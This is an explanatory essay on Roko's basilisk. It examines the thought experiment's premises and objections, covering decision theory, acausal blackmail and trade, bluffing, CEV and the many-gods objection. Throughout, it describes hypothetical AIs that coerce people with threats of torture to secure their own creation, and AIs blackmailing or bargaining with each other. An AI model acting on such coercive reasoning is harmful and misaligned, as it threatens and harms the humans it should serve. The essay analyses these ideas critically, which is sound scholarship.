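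Trade between branches is the most interesting possibility, because the good AI on one branch might help people on the others. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes a more developed version of this trade. Civilisations that build a good AI would simulate unfriendly ones and give planets to those that spared their simulated humans. A real unfriendly AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare the real humans. Both sides can gain because many people's values have diminishing returns. These people care far more about keeping the Earth than about having one more planet among billions, whereas an AI that only wants paperclips would swap one planet for several.

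The number of planets a good AI must give up depends on the weight of the branches. Suppose that good AIs control 10% of the total weight and paperclip-makers the other 90%. To compensate for one planet spared on every bad branch, the good AIs must give up nine planets on each of theirs. If a good AI existed only on the lottery winner's branches, with one hundred-millionth of the weight, it would have to give up about 100 million planets on each. A civilisation that had spread across a whole galaxy might be able to spare that many, so the trick might still help if nearly every other branch is lost. But if good AIs arise on even 1% of the branches without any gambling, they can make the same offer by giving up 99 planets, and the lottery winner adds at most a millionth to what they have to trade with.

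## Does the threat work? Objections and replies

If the AI's threat is empty, donors don't need a lottery ticket or any other way out. Most of the LessWrong users who answered Roko thought it was empty. In his furious reply of 24 July, Yudkowsky made two objections that people still use. He said that everyone should ignore such threats, and that nobody knows enough about a future AI to give it a reason to carry one out. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things", and many readers concluded that he believed the argument.

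### Punishing people after the fact

By the time the AI exists, donors have already given whatever they were going to give. Torturing them would use up resources and couldn't increase what SIAI received in 2010. An AI that cares only about what its actions will cause would therefore not torture them, and donors who can work this out have nothing to fear from it. Armstrong's baron is in the same position once the countess has refused to pay.

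The objection that the AI would have no incentive to follow through on its threat uses the same reasoning by which causal decision theory tells you to defect against your own copy, and anyone who accepts TDT has already rejected that reasoning. On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky called the lack of any such incentive the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk, but acknowledged that most challenges to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma are implicitly challenges to this objection too.

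A subtler version of the objection is that an agent can gain from being predictable, but Roko's AI had no chance to become predictable before the people it threatens made their decisions. The baron could bind himself before the countess made up her mind. *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes an argument that an AI can't follow a strategy from a time before anyone had written its source code. A related argument is that an AI that starts out reasoning causally might rewrite itself to keep its promises and carry out its threats, because it would gain from others believing them. But it would have no reason to do this for people who made their decisions before it existed.

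A TDT agent doesn't need to have existed in 2010, though, as long as somebody then could predict it accurately enough. The objection therefore defeats the fourth premise (that the AI counts the extra donations as a benefit of its policy) only if the AI reasons causally or started out that way, and Roko was writing about an AI that decides acausally.

### Refusing to pay

A threat is worth making only if somebody might give in to it. If none of the 1,000 donors in the illustration responds, *f* is zero, so the AI gains nothing, and its punishments are as bad as 10,000 deaths. An AI that foresaw this would not adopt the policy.

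Yudkowsky made this point in his reply to Roko, describing an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. It pays to be someone who predictably keeps bargains and refuses blackmail, because trade leaves you better off than if the other party had never thought of you, while blackmail leaves you worse off. Once everyone behaves this way, nobody gains by changing, since a trader who stopped cooperating would lose their partners and a blackmailer would spend resources on punishments that gained them nothing. Yudkowsky also suggested that a Friendly AI could cancel out whatever a blackmailer had gained from people who did give in.

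He couldn't prove any of this in 2010. He wrote that a proof would have to wait for "a better worked-out version of TDT", and that until then people should regard it as obvious.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a paper on functional decision theory, a successor to TDT. The paper includes a case much like the baron's. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly, and runs the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay. An agent using causal decision theory who receives the demand pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. An agent using functional decision theory would refuse, so the blackmailer never runs the program and the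 agent loses nothing.

The paper's other blackmail case concerns a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she won't. Paying would be a sign that the house is sound, but it wouldn't get rid of any termites. Under both functional and causal decision theory, she should not pay. This case is less relevant to Roko's argument because the predictor isn't threatening to do anything to her.

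The first result is closer to what Yudkowsky needed, but it depends on the blackmailer leaving refusers alone. A blackmailer who had committed to running the program on everybody would ruin an agent who refused. If each side can gain by committing first, the result may be a "commitment race", which brings back the question LessWrong's commenters had asked about the baron and the countess.

Yudkowsky's answer is to make such commitments unprofitable. Suppose he and another person have $10 to divide. He thinks $5 each is fair, but she threatens to leave them both with nothing unless she gets $6. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so her demand would earn her slightly less on average than the $5 she could have had by asking for the fair share. He expects this approach to work in every case of this kind but does not claim to have proved it.

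Even a perfect theory of refusal wouldn't fully answer Roko, because his AI doesn't need everyone to give in. In the illustration, one donor in 1,000 is enough. The other 999 suffer however firmly they refused, unless the AI can tell them apart from people who might give in and spares them. The third premise, that the threat would make some donors give more, therefore fails for refusers whom the AI can recognise. For the group, it depends on how people actually behave.

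*Roko's basilisk*, RationalWiki's article, reports that in a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, 8.8% of the 1,606 people who answered the question said they had felt anxiety about the basilisk at some point. Another 11.8% said they had, but only because they worried about everything. Respondents chose to take part, so the true figures may be quite different. The survey also measured anxiety, which would help the AI only if it led to donations. Some LessWrong users reacted to the basilisk by trying to work out how to erase the traces of their lives, so that no future AI could reconstruct them.

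LessWrong also had a real case of blackmail. In late 2010 a user angry about the deletions threatened to make the end of the world slightly more likely whenever he saw the moderators censor a post. He planned to email right-wing bloggers, hoping to get harmful regulation passed. Yudkowsky did not give in, but his willingness to refuse hadn't prevented the threat, because a policy of refusing only deters blackmailers who can predict it.

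### Telling a threat from a bluff

The AI would do best if people believed in the punishment and gave their money, and it then didn't punish anyone. Yudkowsky made this his main objection in 2014. In the prisoner's dilemma, you do best if you defect while the other player cooperates, believing that you will too. To cooperate safely, the other player needs very good evidence about how you decide. Roko's donors would need equally good evidence that the AI was not bluffing. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even deliberately.

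This is the most damaging objection, because it holds even if some people are frightened into donating. Suppose the 100 donors in the illustration give more because they expect punishment, but would have given just as much to an AI that was bluffing. Their extra donations are worth 1,000,000 lives whether or not the AI punishes anyone. Punishing the other 900 people would then do harm equivalent to 9,000 deaths and gain nothing.

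A defender of the threat might reply that punishment can be worthwhile even if it is only weakly connected to the donations. If each of the 100 donors had a 1% chance of seeing through a bluff and keeping their money, a real threat would bring in one more donation on average than a bluff. That donation is worth 10,000 lives, slightly more than the harm. The AI would do better by bluffing only if that chance were below 0.9%.

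The larger the stakes, the weaker the connection can be between what donors do and what the AI will really do. *Roko's basilisk* records that when a commenter thought even one in a billion was too high a probability for Roko's AI, Roko answered that the possible gain could outweigh such odds, since 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. On those figures, the threat would fail only if there were almost no such connection, and donors being very bad at spotting a bluff would not be enough.

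But bigger stakes also magnify any effect in the other direction. Somebody who became certain that SIAI's AI would torture people might well oppose SIAI instead of donating. The AI would then lose support by making its threat real. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger, so the fourth premise has no real support for humans, though no one has disproved it.

The objection also makes sense of an odd instruction in Yudkowsky's first reply, where he told Roko, in capital letters, not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might blackmail him. If ignorance protects you, studying the AI closely enough to know whether it is bluffing could only put you in danger. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure that he did either.

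### Would a good AI torture anyone?

Roko's AI is supposed to carry out humanity's wishes, and most people don't wish for torture. Yudkowsky gave a probability of "~0" that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping to create it. He thought threats of torture went against ordinary human values, so an AI that made them wouldn't be Friendly. This contradicts Roko's fifth premise, because even a large total benefit wouldn't make the harm acceptable.

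Roko assumed that the AI would add up benefits and harms as a simple utilitarian does, and LessWrong's readers had some reason to expect that. In 2007 Yudkowsky had asked them whether it was worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an enormous number of people each to get a dust speck in the eye. He thought the torture was obviously the better choice if the number was large enough. A reader who remembered this could reasonably wonder whether his AI would sacrifice a few hundred donors.

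But CEV was meant to follow the extrapolated wishes of humanity, not its inventor's ethics. It was supposed to act only where people's wishes agreed, and strong opposition could stop it. The donors' own wishes would count too. RationalWiki mentions Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a happy city that depends on the torture of one child. Most readers don't consider the city their ideal.

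People who knew more and thought better might accept something that horrifies us now. Nobody has extrapolated anyone's volition, so nobody can rule this out. People already accept punishment as a deterrent, but usually under laws that offenders could have read beforehand, and hardly anyone wants to jail people for giving too little to charity. The novelist Charles Stross objected that people alive today would have only a very indirect influence on an AI that had grown by improving itself. He wrote that blaming them for not creating it sooner would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee him. That is a good objection to the justice of the punishment. Roko had never defended its justice, but the objection matters here because people's sense of justice is part of what CEV is supposed to extrapolate.

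The fifth premise is therefore probably false for CEV as Yudkowsky described it. He added that if he had expected a design to torture people, he would "just build a different AI instead". Roko had asked for almost the same thing, so their disagreement was about whether CEV would punish donors.

### Why Yudkowsky deleted the post

This objection raises the question of why Yudkowsky deleted the post. In 2014 he said that he had never thought Roko was right about CEV, but had immediately seen the post as one of a large class of similar ideas about other kinds of AI, and feared that some unknown variant might get round the objections. He regarded these ideas as potential information hazards, meaning information that can harm the people who learn it. He thought that reading about them did nobody any good, so even a small chance of harm was reason enough to delete the post.

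Yudkowsky's words in 2010 mostly fit this account. In his reply to Roko, he wrote about "distant superintelligences" in general and didn't say that CEV would torture anyone. But he sounded less confident at the time, writing in the deletion notice that everything discussed in the post was "hopefully" untrue. He later called removing the post "a huge mistake", and said he had been foolish to yell at Roko and should have made clear that he disagreed with him.

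He also banned the subject from LessWrong, and the ban lasted until October 2015. It left frightened readers with much less access to the counterarguments, many of which had been in the deleted comments.

### An AI that punishes the opposite

Even a donor who is willing to give in has to know what the AI wants. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that it was just as reasonable to imagine an opposing AI as the one Roko described. This is the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* explains that the wager goes wrong by treating Christianity and atheism as the only options. There might be a god who punishes people for pretending to believe, and there might equally be an AI like AM, the computer in a Harlan Ellison story, which hates humanity for having made it. Such an AI would presumably make the people who paid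 for its development suffer first.

If a donor sees a 1% chance of punishment for giving too little and a 1% chance of the same punishment for giving at all, the two threats cancel out. If the second chance is only 0.5%, the donor still has some reason to give. The objection therefore works only if the opposing AI is at least roughly as likely as Roko's. Roko's defenders can reply that SIAI hoped to build an AI that acted on CEV, while nobody was trying to build AM.

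But Roko's own argument includes a more plausible opponent, the unfriendly AI that donations to SIAI were supposed to make less likely. If it decided acausally, it would have the same kind of reason to punish people for giving that the good AI has to punish them for not giving, and no human values to hold it back. SIAI's supporters thought careless builders would produce an unfriendly AI by default, so on their own view donors had at least as much to fear from it as from the good AI.

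*Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* defends Pascal by arguing that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for considering only one religion. This allows for a Jewish, a Christian and a Muslim Pascal, each with his own wager. A supporter of SIAI might likewise be blameless for considering only SIAI's AI. But that wouldn't make other AIs less likely to exist, and supporters of other projects would have different AIs to worry about. The objection seriously weakens the third premise, because a donor who took all the threats seriously wouldn't know whether giving more was the safe choice. It doesn't prove that the threats balance exactly.

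Roko seems to have come to accept this view. *Roko's basilisk* cites a 2020 tweet in which he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and argued that the many-gods objection refutes both. His opinion of AI had also changed by March 2025, when he appeared on Doom Debates' *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!* (2025). He now thought that making an AI safe would be easy, and that although the fighting over superintelligence was very dangerous, humanity was in even more danger without AI.

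### Newer versions of the threat

People who still take the threat seriously mostly have in mind the later version of the AI, whose goal is just to exist, so the objection about human values doesn't apply. They argue that the threats don't cancel out because Roko's version is by far the best known, and an AI has more to gain from a threat that people have heard of. They also point out that many readers are still frightened after years of counterarguments. They suggest that if the punishment would take too many resources, the AI could carry it out in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the worlds where it exists.

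These arguments don't solve the problem of the bluff. Punishing people in only one world out of 100 would take fewer resources, but it would still waste them if people would have given the same amount anyway. Fame doesn't help much either, because which AI gets built will depend on who builds it and how, and very little on which thought experiment is popular. Paying the best-known blackmailer also gives others a reason to try blackmail. Those who remain worried answer that even a 1% chance of torture is too much to ignore. But that chance is a reason to pay only if paying makes the torture less likely, and they haven't shown that it does.

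Blackmail might be a more serious problem between advanced AIs. Two AIs that could read each other's code might be able to prove how the other would behave without running a computationally intensive simulation, and then neither could bluff. Some people who think the threat fails against humans worry about blackmail between AIs for this reason. Others expect a great many such AIs to exist, most of which would benefit from a general rule against coercion. It is unclear whether the rule would protect humans, whose position one pessimist compares to that of the microbes we kill with soap.

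AIs that understand each other this well could also trade. *could roko's basilisk acasually bargain with a paperclip* describes a hypothetical bargain between an AI that cares about humans and one that only wants paperclips. The more likely the first AI is to be created, the more it can offer, and the more of the universe the second would let humans keep. The humans take no part in the bargain and only affect how likely the first AI is to exist. A commenter asked what was acausal about that, since people would support the AI simply because doing so leads to a better result. The bargain would also give people a reason to help without a threat.
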